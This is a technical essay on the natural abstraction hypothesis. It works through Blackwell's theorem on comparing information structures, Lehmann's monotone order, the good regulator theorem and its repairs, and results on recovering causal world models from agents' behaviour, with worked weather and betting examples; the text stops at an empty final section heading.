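# Natural abstractions and retargetability: when agents with different goals want the same summary of the world

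## The question and the model

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide variety of agents in the same environment will use approximately the same high-level concepts. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, or a trained AI system. An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest. John Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, gives the example of a water bottle. The bottle contains roughly 6 × 10²³ particles (a mole), but six numbers are enough to specify its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

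In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AI alignment research podcast AXRP, Wentworth laid out the hypothesis that many kinds of minds, if they arise under selection pressure in our physical world, will converge on roughly the same abstractions. On this hypothesis, those abstractions are mostly the ones people already use, and they come mostly from information that still matters far away from its origin. The host, Daniel Filan, asked how many agents count as "a lot", and agents of what kind. Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not address that yet.

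One way to address it is through goals. An agent that can keep only some information about its surroundings has to choose what to keep, and the right choice depends on its goals. Under this reading, the hypothesis is that an abstraction is natural to the extent that many goals favour keeping the same information. The forum author paulom (2023) built a model on this reading in *Natural Abstraction*.

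### A weak form and a strong form

In the weak form of the hypothesis, most agents prefer some abstractions to others. As paulom remarks, this is obviously true, since anyone can make up a useless abstraction. In the AXRP interview, Filan gave the example of an object made of a random bit of Jupiter, a random bit of Mars and a random bit of Wentworth's hat. Hardly any goal gives an agent a reason to track such an object.

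In the strong form, most agents settle on a small number of abstractions. Many positions are possible between the strong and weak forms. A short list of candidate concepts would be manageable even if agents with different goals picked different ones, and paulom would also accept a continuous family of candidates if it had few enough dimensions.

Only the stronger versions would be of much practical use for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. What people want mostly concerns abstractions, such as Wentworth's examples of pants, windows and trees, rather than quantum field fluctuations. Someone who wants an AI system to leave the trees standing can point it at trees only if it has the concept of a tree, or one that translates into it. If the strong form is true, and human concepts are among the few that agents settle on, a capable system will probably have such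 a concept whether or not its makers planned for it, and researchers who examine the network have a good chance of finding it. If only the weak form is true, the system will have some useful way of dividing up the forest, but it may not match the way people do.

Human language gives some reason to think that there are few usable concepts. A baby often needs only one or two examples to learn the word "apple". If we treat an image as a million bits, as Wentworth roughly does in the AXRP interview, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and everything else. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining ways, so a learner with no prior expectations would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about what sorts of things have names. But babies share a brain design with the adults who teach them,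 so the argument is much better evidence about people than about machines.

For machines, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to the large amount of interpretable structure in today's neural networks, including apparent representations of human concepts. They also describe the main difficulty, which the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous: two models can make the same testable predictions about the world yet have radically different internal structures.

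### A game of four steps

The 2023 model leaves out most of what goes on inside an agent and concerns only what the agent's decisions can depend on. An agent is smaller than the world around it. It therefore maps a large number of possible situations to a smaller number of internal states, and its choice of action depends on the internal state alone. As a game, this has four steps:

1. A state of the world occurs.
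2. The agent writes a signal, which can depend on the state.
3. The agent takes an action, which can depend on the signal but not directly on the state.
4. The agent receives some utility, which depends on the state and the action.

The agent in this model is like someone who looks out of the window, writes a short note, forgets the view and then acts on the note. Economists and decision theorists already study this game.

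The game has finite sets of states X, signals M and actions A. An *encoder*, or *information structure*, is a map φ from states to signals. The map may be random, like a thermometer that sometimes gives a wrong reading, so φ(m | x) is the probability that the agent writes signal m in state x. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a | m) of taking action a after signal m. A *goal*, or *utility function*, U assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In this simplest version of the game, an outcome is a pair of a state and an action, so its utility is U(x, a). The *capacity* |M| is the number of distinct signals. When it is smaller than the number of states, the agent has to discard information.

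An encoder without randomness sends each state to a single signal. It divides the states into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same group. This division is called a *partition*. The names of the signals make no difference. An agent that writes "1" for cold and "2" for hot has the same information as one that swaps the numbers, and can do equally well at any goal, so the two encoders count as one information structure in the model.

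The *value* of an information structure for a goal, U(φ), is the expected utility of the best policy that sees only the signal. To compute it, take each signal in turn, work out how likely each state is given that signal, and pick the action with the highest expected utility. Then average over the signals according to how often each one occurs. In symbols:

U(φ) = max over π of Σ p(x) · φ(m | x) · π(a | m) · U(x, a)

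The sum runs over all states x, signals m and actions a. By convention, every state x has the same probability p(x). An agent with goal U prefers φ to φ′ when U(φ) ≥ U(φ′). Different goals can belong to different agents or be different tasks that one agent faces.

Randomness in the encoder never helps an agent with a single goal. Suppose the agent sometimes writes one signal and sometimes another for the same state. The policy assigns an action to each signal, and one of those actions is at least as good as the other in that state, so the agent loses nothing by always writing the signal that leads to it. So we only need to consider partitions of the states when we study one goal at a time.

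### Four kinds of weather, two signals

The question of what to keep matters only when signals are scarce, meaning that there are fewer signals than states and fewer signals than actions. With at least as many signals as states, the agent can give every state its own signal. No information is lost, so agents with different goals can all use the same encoder and still do as well as possible. With at least as many signals as actions, the agent can work out the best action while it still sees the state, and record that action. Two agents may then record different things, but each still does as well as possible.

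Signals are scarce if, for example, there are four equally likely kinds of weather (hot and wet, hot and dry, cold and wet, cold and dry) but only two signals. An agent can take or leave a coat and take or leave an umbrella, which makes four possible actions. One agent's goal concerns only the coat. It gets utility 1 if it takes the coat on a cold day or leaves it on a hot day, and 0 otherwise. Another agent's goal concerns only the umbrella. It gets utility 1 if it takes the umbrella on a wet day or leaves it on a dry day, and 0 otherwise.

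Suppose the signals record temperature. The coat agent makes the right choice every day, so its value is 1. The umbrella agent learns nothing about rain, because wet and dry are equally likely after either signal. It is right half the time whatever it does, so its value is 1/2. If the signals record rain instead, the coat agent gets 1/2 and the umbrella agent gets 1. The coat agent therefore keeps temperature and discards rain, while the umbrella agent does the opposite.

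There are seven ways to divide four states into two groups, so five remain. Four of these separate one state, such as hot and wet, from the other three. After the signal for hot and wet, the coat agent leaves the coat and is right. After the other signal, the day is cold in two cases out of three, so the agent takes the coat and is right in those two. It is therefore right in three states out of four, a value of 3/4, and the same reasoning gives 3/4 for the umbrella agent. The last division groups hot and wet with cold and dry, and hot and dry with cold and wet. Each group contains one hot and one cold state, and one wet and one dry state, so both agents are back at 1/2.

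The model has two more agents. One cares equally about both items and gets 1/2 for each right choice. The other has an odd goal. It gets 1 for taking the coat on days that are hot and wet or cold and dry, and 1 for leaving it on other days.

| The two signals separate | Coat | Umbrella | Both equally | Odd goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot from cold | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| wet from dry | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
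| one kind of weather from the other three | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| the crosswise groups | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent whose goal depends on both items would score 1 with four signals. With two signals, its best score is 3/4, and six of the seven partitions achieve it, so there may be no single best summary even for one goal.

Without the odd goal, the table gives a small example of the weak form, because the other three agents could agree to avoid the crosswise division. It scores 1/2 for each of them, and no division scores lower. Adding the odd goal ends that agreement, because the crosswise division is the best of the seven for that goal. Every partition has some goal that favors it in this way, as paulom shows with a short construction. For any partition into k groups, each group is assigned its own action, and the utility is 1 for the action assigned to the actual state's group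 and 0 for any other. Among partitions into k groups, only the chosen one earns the full 1.

If goals may assign any utility to any pair of state and action, no way of using a limited set of signals is best for every goal. Agents with different goals can therefore converge on the same summary only if the goals are restricted, or if they are counted in a way that keeps the odd ones from weighing too much. One such way of counting uses retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable when a fixed relabelling of its goal reverses every choice of one option over another. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli used this property to study which options agents tend to favour across many goals, and paulom applies their approach to the choice of what information to keep.

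### Sharing information and sharing concepts

If two agents use the same abstraction, their decisions depend on the same coarse information about the world. A shared information structure is therefore necessary for a shared abstraction, but paulom does not claim that it is sufficient. If signals are scarce and two goals favour different information, agents that pursue those goals well will not share an abstraction. Even agents whose goals favour the same information may represent it differently.

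In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described an extreme case in which an agent encrypts all its inputs and decrypts its outputs. Everything in between would look like pure noise, but the agent could still behave optimally. In the four-step game, this encryption can amount to renaming the signals, so the encrypting agent and a plain one have the same information structure. A researcher looking for the concept "cold" inside both might find it quickly in the plain agent and never in the other. The game also doesn't represent similarity between states or parts of a signal, and it assumes that the agent finds its best policy without using any computation. Human concepts do have parts, and some are closer to each other than others, as sleet is closer to snow than to a heatwave.

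It can also be hard to tell whether two agents have the same information structure. Standard image classifiers mostly agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a 2026 forum post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, calls this agreement superficial. A change that people barely notice in a picture of an apple can make a classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. In terms of the game, the classifier and the person group everyday images the same way but group some other images differently, so a test that uses only everyday images will not reveal the difference.

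## 1951–1953: Blackwell's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose between two information structures before it learns its goal. Sometimes the agent will do at least as well with one as with the other under every possible goal. Blackwell's theorem identifies exactly when this happens, and so which preferences about information all agents share.

David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied the question for statisticians. A statistician observes data whose distribution depends on an unknown state of the world, chooses an action, and suffers a loss that depends on the action and the state. Blackwell used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, for every set of actions, the statistician can achieve with A any losses achievable with B. He showed that it makes no difference whether statisticians minimise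 their average loss or their worst-case loss.

He then compared this definition with a simpler one, under which the less informative experiment is the more informative one with noise added. Adding noise never helps, so the simpler definition implies the first. The converse is that every less informative experiment is a noisy version of the more informative one. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two states. Sherman and Stein proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

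### Garbling and attainable outcomes

In the four-step game, the experiment is the encoder φ. An information structure φ′ is a *garbling* of φ if an agent can produce the signals of φ′ by processing the signals of φ, without looking at the world again. In symbols, there is a map γ, possibly random, from the signals of φ to the signals of φ′ such that

φ′(m′ | x) = Σ γ(m′ | m) · φ(m | x)

for every state x and every signal m′ of φ′. The sum runs over the signals m of φ. What matters is that γ depends on m alone and has no access to x.

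If a note records which of the four kinds of weather occurred, crossing out the part about rain leaves a note about temperature, so the temperature note is a garbling of the full note. Copying the temperature wrongly one time in ten garbles it further. But no processing can turn a note about temperature into a note about rain, because the temperature note is the same for a cold, wet day and a cold, dry day.

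The *attainable outcomes* D(φ) are the probability distributions over state-action pairs that an agent can produce with a policy that uses φ. With temperature signals, an agent can carry an umbrella on cold days, every day, or whenever a coin lands heads, but it can't carry one on exactly the wet days.

Blackwell's theorem is that three conditions are equivalent:

1. φ′ is a garbling of φ.
2. For every finite set of actions, D(φ′) lies inside D(φ).
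3. For every finite set of actions and every goal U, U(φ) ≥ U(φ′).

When they hold, φ *dominates* φ′.

### The proof

The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) contain a short proof, based on one by the economist Henrique de Oliveira. Most of it follows directly from the definitions.

Condition 1 implies condition 2 because an agent that has φ can do the garbling itself. It receives a signal of φ, applies γ to get a signal of φ′, and then follows whatever policy it would have used with φ′. So it can bring about everything that an agent with φ′ can.

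To show that condition 2 implies condition 1, let the available actions be the signals of φ′, so that acting means announcing a signal. An agent with φ′ can announce the signal it received. By condition 2, an agent with φ has a policy that, in each state, produces the same distribution of announcements. That policy maps signals of φ to signals of φ′, so it is the required garbling.

Condition 2 also implies condition 3. If D(φ) contains everything in D(φ′), the best option in D(φ) is at least as good as the best in D(φ′), whatever the goal.

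The remaining step, from condition 3 to condition 2, needs some geometry. Suppose condition 2 fails, so that some distribution d′ is in D(φ′) but not in D(φ). We need to find a goal for which φ′ is better. A distribution over pairs of state and action is a list of numbers, one for each pair, so we can treat it as a point in a space with |X| · |A| dimensions. The set D(φ) is convex: an agent that can bring about two distributions can also bring about any mixture of them, by choosing at random which policy to follow. It is also bounded and includes its boundary. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that a flat surface can divide such a set from any point outside it. In numbers, there are weights u(x, a) and a threshold b such that

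Σ u(x, a) · d(x, a) < b for every d in D(φ), and Σ u(x, a) · d′(x, a) > b.

If we treat the weights as utilities, the sums are expected utilities. An agent with this goal gets less than b under every policy that uses φ, but can get more than b by using φ′. Condition 3 therefore fails too, which completes the proof.

In the weather example, let φ record temperature and φ′ record rain, and let d′ be the outcome of carrying an umbrella on exactly the wet days. The umbrella agent's goal has value 1/2 on every distribution attainable with temperature signals and value 1 on d′, so any threshold between 1/2 and 1 separates d′ from those distributions.

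Treating all states as equally likely does not affect dominance, as long as every state has some chance of occurring. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) point out in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that changing the probability of a state from p(x) to q(x) has the same effect as multiplying all utilities in that state by q(x)/p(x). Condition 3 covers every goal, so it covers the rescaled ones too. It is enough to check goals with as many actions as φ′ has signals, because the agent never needs more actions than signals. In practice, the quickest test is to look for the map γ directly by linear programming.

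### Dominance between partitions

By Blackwell's theorem, partition A dominates partition B exactly when A *refines* B, meaning that each group in A lies within a single group in B.

If φ refines φ′, the agent can merge groups of φ to get φ′, and merging is a garbling. If φ does not refine φ′, then φ groups together two states that φ′ separates. The agent with φ gets the same signal in both states, so no processing of that signal can separate them, and φ′ is not a garbling of φ.

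Merging groups reduces their number, so a partition cannot dominate a different partition that has as many groups or more. None of the seven ways to divide the four kinds of weather into two groups therefore dominates another. Even the crosswise division is not dominated by any of the other six, because the agent with the odd goal needs it.

An extra signal doesn't guarantee dominance either. Suppose the agent has one signal for cold days, one for hot wet days, and one for hot dry days. This partition refines the division into hot and cold, so it is at least as good as that division for every goal, but it does not refine the division into wet and dry. The umbrella agent makes the right choice on hot days but has to guess on cold ones, so it gets a value of 3/4, while two signals, one for wet days and one for dry, would give it 1.

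To serve both the coat agent and the umbrella agent perfectly, a partition has to refine both of theirs. The coarsest partition that does this keeps all four kinds of weather apart. For noisy information structures, there may be no such smallest sufficient summary. Bertschinger and Rauh show that with three or more states, two structures need not have a least informative structure among those that dominate both.

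### More information can be worse

The usual measure of how much information a summary carries is *mutual information*, the average amount, in bits, by which a signal reduces uncertainty about the state. If one structure dominates another, it carries at least as much mutual information, since processing a signal cannot add any. But a structure can carry more mutual information than another without dominating it. The three-signal partition above carries 1.5 bits about the weather and the division into wet and dry carries only 1, yet the umbrella agent does better with the wet/dry division.

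Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give a more surprising example. There are three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. Two information structures, φ₁ and φ₂, each give a signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After each signal, the states have these probabilities:

| Signal | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
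| φ₁ gives 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| φ₁ gives 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| φ₂ gives 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| φ₂ gives 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The mutual information is about 0.31 bits for φ₁ and 0.66 bits for φ₂. Suppose the agent bets on either state 1 or state 2, with utility 1 for a correct bet and 0 otherwise. With φ₁, it bets on state 1 after signal 0 and on state 2 after signal 1. Each bet is right half the time, so the value is 1/2. With φ₂, its best bet is right a quarter of the time after signal 0 and half the time after signal 1, so the value is 3/8. The agent does worse with φ₂, which carries about twice as much information, because much of that information is about state 0, where no bet can win.

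If we replace a true state of 0 or 1 with the result of a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, and then apply φ₂, the signals have exactly the same statistics as those of φ₁. So blurring these two states together before the measurement destroys information but still helps this agent. Without the blurring, φ₂ gives signal 1 two thirds of the time when the state is 1 and always when the state is 2, so the agent often confuses the two states it can bet on. With the blurring, φ₂ gives signal 1 only one third of the time when the state is 1. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the theorem is about noise added after the measurement, which can never help.

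An agent that stores as many bits as possible may therefore still store the wrong ones. If two goals favour the same summary, the number of bits it contains cannot fully explain why.

### Smaller classes of goals

One experiment dominates another only if it is at least as useful for every goal, including very strange ones. Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, thought this requirement too strong to be a reasonable basis for comparing experiments. He proposed considering only *monotone* decision problems, in which states and actions are ordered and higher actions suit higher states. Choosing clothes for the temperature is an example, if we order days from cold to hot and clothes from heavy to light.

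With monotone goals, far fewer partitions are worth considering. Suppose there are ten possible temperatures and two signals. There are 511 ways to divide ten states into two groups. But an agent with two signals uses at most two outfits, and if the lighter one is better at some temperature, it is also better at every higher one. The agent therefore only needs to know whether the temperature is above or below some cutoff. There are nine possible cutoffs, so for every monotone goal one of nine partitions is best. None of the nine dominates another, even for monotone goals, because each is best for some agent that should change clothes at exactly that cutoff.

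Lehmann's order adds more agreement when signals are noisy. It applies to structures in which higher signals are stronger evidence for higher states. In *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, Cheng and Kim (2024) explain that the noise in a garbling depends only on the signal, while in Lehmann's order it may also depend on the state, provided it makes higher signals more likely in lower states.

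Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally likely, and a thermometer shows only "cool" or "warm". It shows "warm" on 10% of cold days, 50% of mild days and 90% of hot days. A second thermometer works the same way on mild and hot days, but on cold days a defect turns a third of its "cool" readings into "warm", so it shows "warm" on 40% of cold days. Neither thermometer's readings are a garbling of the other's, so Blackwell's order doesn't rank them.

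For choosing clothes, the defective thermometer is never better. The defect matters only on cold days, when it sometimes makes the agent wear the lighter of its two outfits. If that outfit were better even on cold days, it would be better on all days, and the agent could ignore the thermometer. But a café that sells soup on cold days and ice cream on hot ones does better with the defective thermometer. It earns 1 if it opens on a cold or hot day, loses 2 if it opens on a mild day, and earns 0 if it stays shut. With the good thermometer, opening only after "warm" earns (0.1 − 1 + 0.9)/3 = 0 on average, and no other policy does better. With the defective one, the same policy earns (0.4 − 1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.1. The café's goal is not monotone, since opening is best at both ends of the scale but not in the middle. If all agents have monotone goals, they can agree that the good thermometer is at least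 as good.

Other restrictions on goals achieve less. Blackwell's 1953 paper introduced weaker orders based only on goals with a limited number of actions. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, shows that the order for two actions also ranks performance measures by how cheaply an employer can use them to motivate a worker whose effort is hidden. That order generally ranks more pairs than Blackwell's order for all goals, but the two coincide when no signal is redundant, which is almost always true when there are fewer signals than states. The two orders always coincide for partitions. If one partition puts two states together and another separates them, a bet on which of the two states occurred is enough to favour the second partition, so agents with only two actions disagree about partitions as much as agents in general do.

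Restricting the goals, as Lehmann's order does, also means that an agent with the better structure may be unable to simulate the worse one. Under Blackwell's order it can always do so by adding noise, but under Lehmann's order the right noise depends on a state that the agent doesn't know. Blackwell's order can be described equivalently by the value of information or by the ways an agent's beliefs can change when it learns more. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) proves that, for agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, any order that ranks more pairs by ignoring some goals loses this equivalence.

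It also matters whether an agent can choose a new source for each goal. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, studies agents that learn their goal first and then pick one source from a set. If all goals are allowed, the set is at least as good as a single rival source for every goal exactly when the rival is dominated by some fixed lottery over the set, which picks a source at random and reveals which one it picked. This equivalence fails if only monotone goals are allowed. Wang constructs two sources and a rival such that, for each monotone goal, at least one of the two is as good as the rival, but no fixed lottery over them is as good as the rival for all monotone goals. The equivalence returns if the agent has to use one source for a bundle of monotone problems. Comparing sources one goal at a time can therefore be misleading when an agent has to keep a single summary for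 many tasks.

### What convergence still needs

When φ does not dominate φ′, we can ask how much an agent could lose by using φ instead of φ′. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the maximum loss across all goals equals the smallest error with which some garbling of φ can imitate φ′. The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced this measure, called *deficiency*, and Wang extends it to sets of sources. An agent can lose up to 1/2 by using temperature in place of rain, as the umbrella agent does. The maximum loss is also 1/2 for every other substitution among temperature, rain and the crosswise division, so the crosswise division is as good as the other two on this measure.

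This tie is unavoidable because nothing in the game distinguishes one state from another. If we swap the labels "hot and dry" and "cold and wet", the division by temperature becomes the division by rain, and each goal becomes another possible goal. So across all goals, whatever is true of temperature is also true of rain, and two partitions can differ only if their groups differ in size. Agents can converge on a particular partition only if the world contains some asymmetry that makes certain distinctions matter to more goals than others.

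Requiring *all* goals to agree is a separate obstacle, because a single exception is enough for the requirement to fail. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about most goals, so to state it we need some way to count or weigh them.

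## 1970–2025: Serving every goal about a system

Many goals concern only part of the world. Someone planning a picnic looks at the sky for evidence of rain and has no other use for the shapes of the clouds. Suppose every goal an agent might receive is about the same part of the world, called the *system*. The agent can then discard any information that has no bearing on the system, whichever goal it receives. Convergence needs this kind of asymmetry. The remaining question is how much information about the system the agent has to keep.

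### The good regulator theorem

An early answer came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system well has to be a model of it. In their setup, the system is in some state, a regulator takes an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The system includes the bird's flight, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They count regulation as successful when the outcome has the lowest possible *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the outcome is always the same.

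Their theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy of outcomes takes the same action whenever the system is in the same state. Suppose the regulator sometimes takes one action in a given state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by choosing the action with the more common outcome more often. If the two outcomes occur 60% and 40% of the time, for instance, shifting them to 70% and 30% lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.88. So a regulator that has reached the minimum never mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state. It may still mix actions with the same outcome, but this has no effect on the entropy, so the simplest regulator doesn't do it.

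There is therefore a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to keep its owner alive successfully and efficiently.

The theorem is too weak to support that conclusion. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the mapping may send every state to the same action. A heater that never switches on would count as a model of the room if leaving it off gave the most predictable temperature. Wentworth notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that copied the state as its output would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators may do equally well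 without being models, though these are more complicated than necessary.

Low entropy isn't always desirable, either. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only some of the time, while one that does nothing always leaves the streets full. Doing nothing gives the outcome lower entropy, so the entropy criterion counts the idle regulator as the "good" one. Wentworth proposed a way to rewrite expected utility as entropy, but agreed that the 1970 proof would not cover it.

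The Good Regulator paper has nevertheless been cited more than 1,700 times, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2024 forum post, which notes that people still dispute whether the paper shows what its title claims. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition of a model is so broad that it covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is not evidence that agents need one.

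### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first lets the regulator see only some evidence x about the system's state s, and has it maximise expected utility. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities of the system's states given x. If two pieces of evidence give the same posterior, the same action is best after both, so an optimal regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly acts on the posterior alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the 1970 result along similar lines, to noisy outcomes and regulators with imperfect knowledge. But this is still only a claim about behaviour, because a regulator that looked up its action in a long table could behave exactly like one that worked out the posterior.

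Wentworth adds a limited memory to make the regulator store the posterior. The result is the four-step game, except that the regulator learns its goal only after writing the signal. The signal must carry as little information as possible without losing utility, and the set of possible goals must be *sufficiently rich*, meaning that any two pieces of evidence that give different posteriors call for different actions under at least one goal.

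Under these conditions, two pieces of evidence get the same signal exactly when they give the same posterior. If the posteriors differ, some goal requires different actions, so the regulator needs different signals to choose correctly. Separate signals for equal posteriors would waste memory, because no goal about the system would require different actions.

Suppose the penalty for carrying an umbrella is c and the penalty for getting caught in the rain without one is 1. The agent should carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is above c. Rain follows haze 30% of the time, thin cloud 30%, dark cloud 60%, and a thunderhead 80%. If c is always 0.5, the agent can use one signal for dark cloud and thunderheads, because it carries the umbrella in both cases. If c might turn out to be 0.7, it needs a separate signal for each. But haze and thin cloud can share a signal whatever c is, because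 no goal about rain depends on which of them the agent saw.

For any one system, a finite list of goals is rich enough, since one goal for each pair of posteriors is sufficient. But paulom showed in the 2023 post that no single finite list is rich enough for every possible system.

Readers of Wentworth's post also applied the result to neural networks. The training data are the evidence, the weights are the signal, and later inputs select the task. Wentworth broadly agreed, but warned that each kind of network would need careful treatment. One reader doubted that real training data are varied enough to make every difference between posteriors matter. If they are not, training would push a network to store only the differences that had affected its performance so far.

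### An order for goals about a system

Wentworth's theorem identifies the smallest signal that is best for every goal about the system, but it does not compare signals that are less than best for some goals. In 2023, paulom extended it to a full order of the same kind as Blackwell's.

Let f(s | x) be the probability that the system is in state s when the agent observes x. We can write f as a matrix with a row for each state s and a column for each observation x, and φ as a matrix with a row for each signal m and a column for each x. Multiplying φ by the transpose of f gives a matrix φfᵀ with a row for each signal and a column for each state of the system. Its entries are

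(φfᵀ)(m, s) = Σ φ(m | x) · f(s | x)

where the sum runs over all observations x. If all observations are equally likely, as we have assumed so far, each entry is proportional to the probability that signal m and state s occur together. For goals about the system, φ dominates φ′ exactly when

φ′fᵀ = γφfᵀ

for some map γ, possibly random, from the signals of φ to those of φ′.

The proof is the same as for Blackwell's theorem, with s in place of x. Expected utility depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state of the system. An agent with φ therefore doesn't have to imitate φ′ after every observation, as long as its signals occur in each state of the system as often as those of φ′ would. Unlike in Blackwell's theorem, the probabilities of the observations can affect which encoder dominates, because a goal about the system can't assign different utilities to the same state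 and action after different observations.

In the earlier weather example, suppose the observation is one of the four kinds of weather and the system is only whether it is wet or dry. If one signal means wet and the other means dry, the rows of φfᵀ are (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the signals mean hot and cold, both rows are (1, 1). Replacing each wet or dry signal with a fair coin toss turns the first matrix into the second, so the division into wet and dry dominates the division into hot and cold, although neither dominates the other when goals can be about anything. The wet and dry division also dominates every other two-signal division, so every agent whose goal is about rain can choose it, whatever else its goal involves.

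### Fewer signals than posteriors

This agreement is possible because there are only two posteriors, certain rain and certain dryness, and two signals are enough to separate them. An example from paulom has three observations, which give the following probabilities for three states of a system:

| Observation | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
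| x₃ | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

As points in space, these posteriors lie on a straight line, with x₂ a third of the way from x₁ to x₃. If the agent has only two signals, it has to merge at least two observations. Suppose its goal is to make money on a bet that pays 1 if the system is in state 2, and that it can also decline the bet. Its average winnings depend on the price of the bet and on which observations it merges:

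| Merged observations | Bet costs 0.28 | Bet costs 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.047 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.037 | 0 |

At the lower price, the agent should bet after x₂ or x₃ but not after x₁, so it loses nothing by merging x₂ and x₃. At the higher price, it should bet only after x₃, so its best choice is to merge x₁ and x₂.

For any goal about the system, merging the two extremes, x₁ and x₃, is never better than merging neighbours. An agent that merges x₂ and x₃ can imitate one that merges x₁ and x₃. If it writes "x₂" after half of its "x₁" signals and a quarter of its "x₂ or x₃" signals, and "x₁ or x₃" otherwise, each new signal occurs with each state of the system exactly as often as it would for the agent being imitated. For state 2, the calculation is 0.5 · 0.25 + 0.25 · (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.30, and the other two states work out in the same way. An agent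 that merges x₁ and x₂ can imitate the x₁ and x₃ merger by a similar method. The posteriors thus make some observations closer to each other than others, which the bare game did not.

But the order does not determine which neighbours to merge. With two signals and ten posteriors on a line, nine cutoffs remain, as they did for the ten temperatures, and each is the single best cutoff for some bet. A line is the most favourable case, because more partitions can remain when the posteriors do not lie on one.

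In general, one encoder is best for every goal about a system only if there is a signal for every posterior. If there are at least two signals but fewer signals than posteriors, some signal has to cover two observations with different posteriors, and some bet is worth taking after one of these observations but not after the other. Two signals, one for "bet" and one for "don't bet", are enough to play this bet perfectly, but an agent that gets the same signal for both observations must sometimes get it wrong. So whatever summary the agent keeps, a different summary of the same size is better for some goal.

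This limits what the repaired theorem implies about natural abstractions. Someone who thinks "it looks like rain" has merged many different probabilities of rain, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent with a different goal to merge the same ones. To get agreement at smaller capacities, paulom had to add a world in which different actions can lead to the same outcomes.

### Where the posterior is

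Wentworth's description of the signal as a model that stores exactly the posterior isn't quite right because, as paulom points out, two systems with different posteriors can have the same best encoder. Suppose that in one town, rain follows a high barometer reading 10% of the time and a low reading 60% of the time. In another town, the figures are 30% and 90%. In both towns, the best encoder records whether the reading was high or low, but the same signal implies a different chance of rain in each.

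The agents in the two towns differ in how they use the signals. If carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 0.2, the agent in the first town should carry one only after a low reading, and the agent in the second town should carry one after either reading. The information in the posterior is therefore in the encoder and the map from goals to policies taken together. That map may be built into the agent before it observes anything. A researcher who examined only the agent's memory would find one of two labels and no probabilities.

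But the agent's choices do reveal the probabilities. If we raise the cost of the umbrella from 0 to 1, the agent stops carrying it when the cost reaches the probability of rain. Later theorems show how to recover a whole model of the environment from switching points like this one in an agent's behaviour.

### Causal models from changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, kept the agent's goal fixed and varied its environment. They represented the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a single decision. The environment may change, for example when a variable is held at a fixed value or a yes-or-no variable is reversed. The agent has a policy for each such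 change and for random mixtures of them.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables its utility depends on, which excludes most tasks where an agent acts on its environment over time. And no single policy can be best in every environment, since the agent would then have no need to adapt. In almost all problems that meet these assumptions, the optimal policies across all the changes determine the complete causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences utility. The rare exceptions include problems where one variable affects how much another fluctuates but never affects expected utility.

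An agent whose expected utility is always within δ of the best possible reveals an approximate model. The errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt measured these errors in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after a change.

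### World models from many goals

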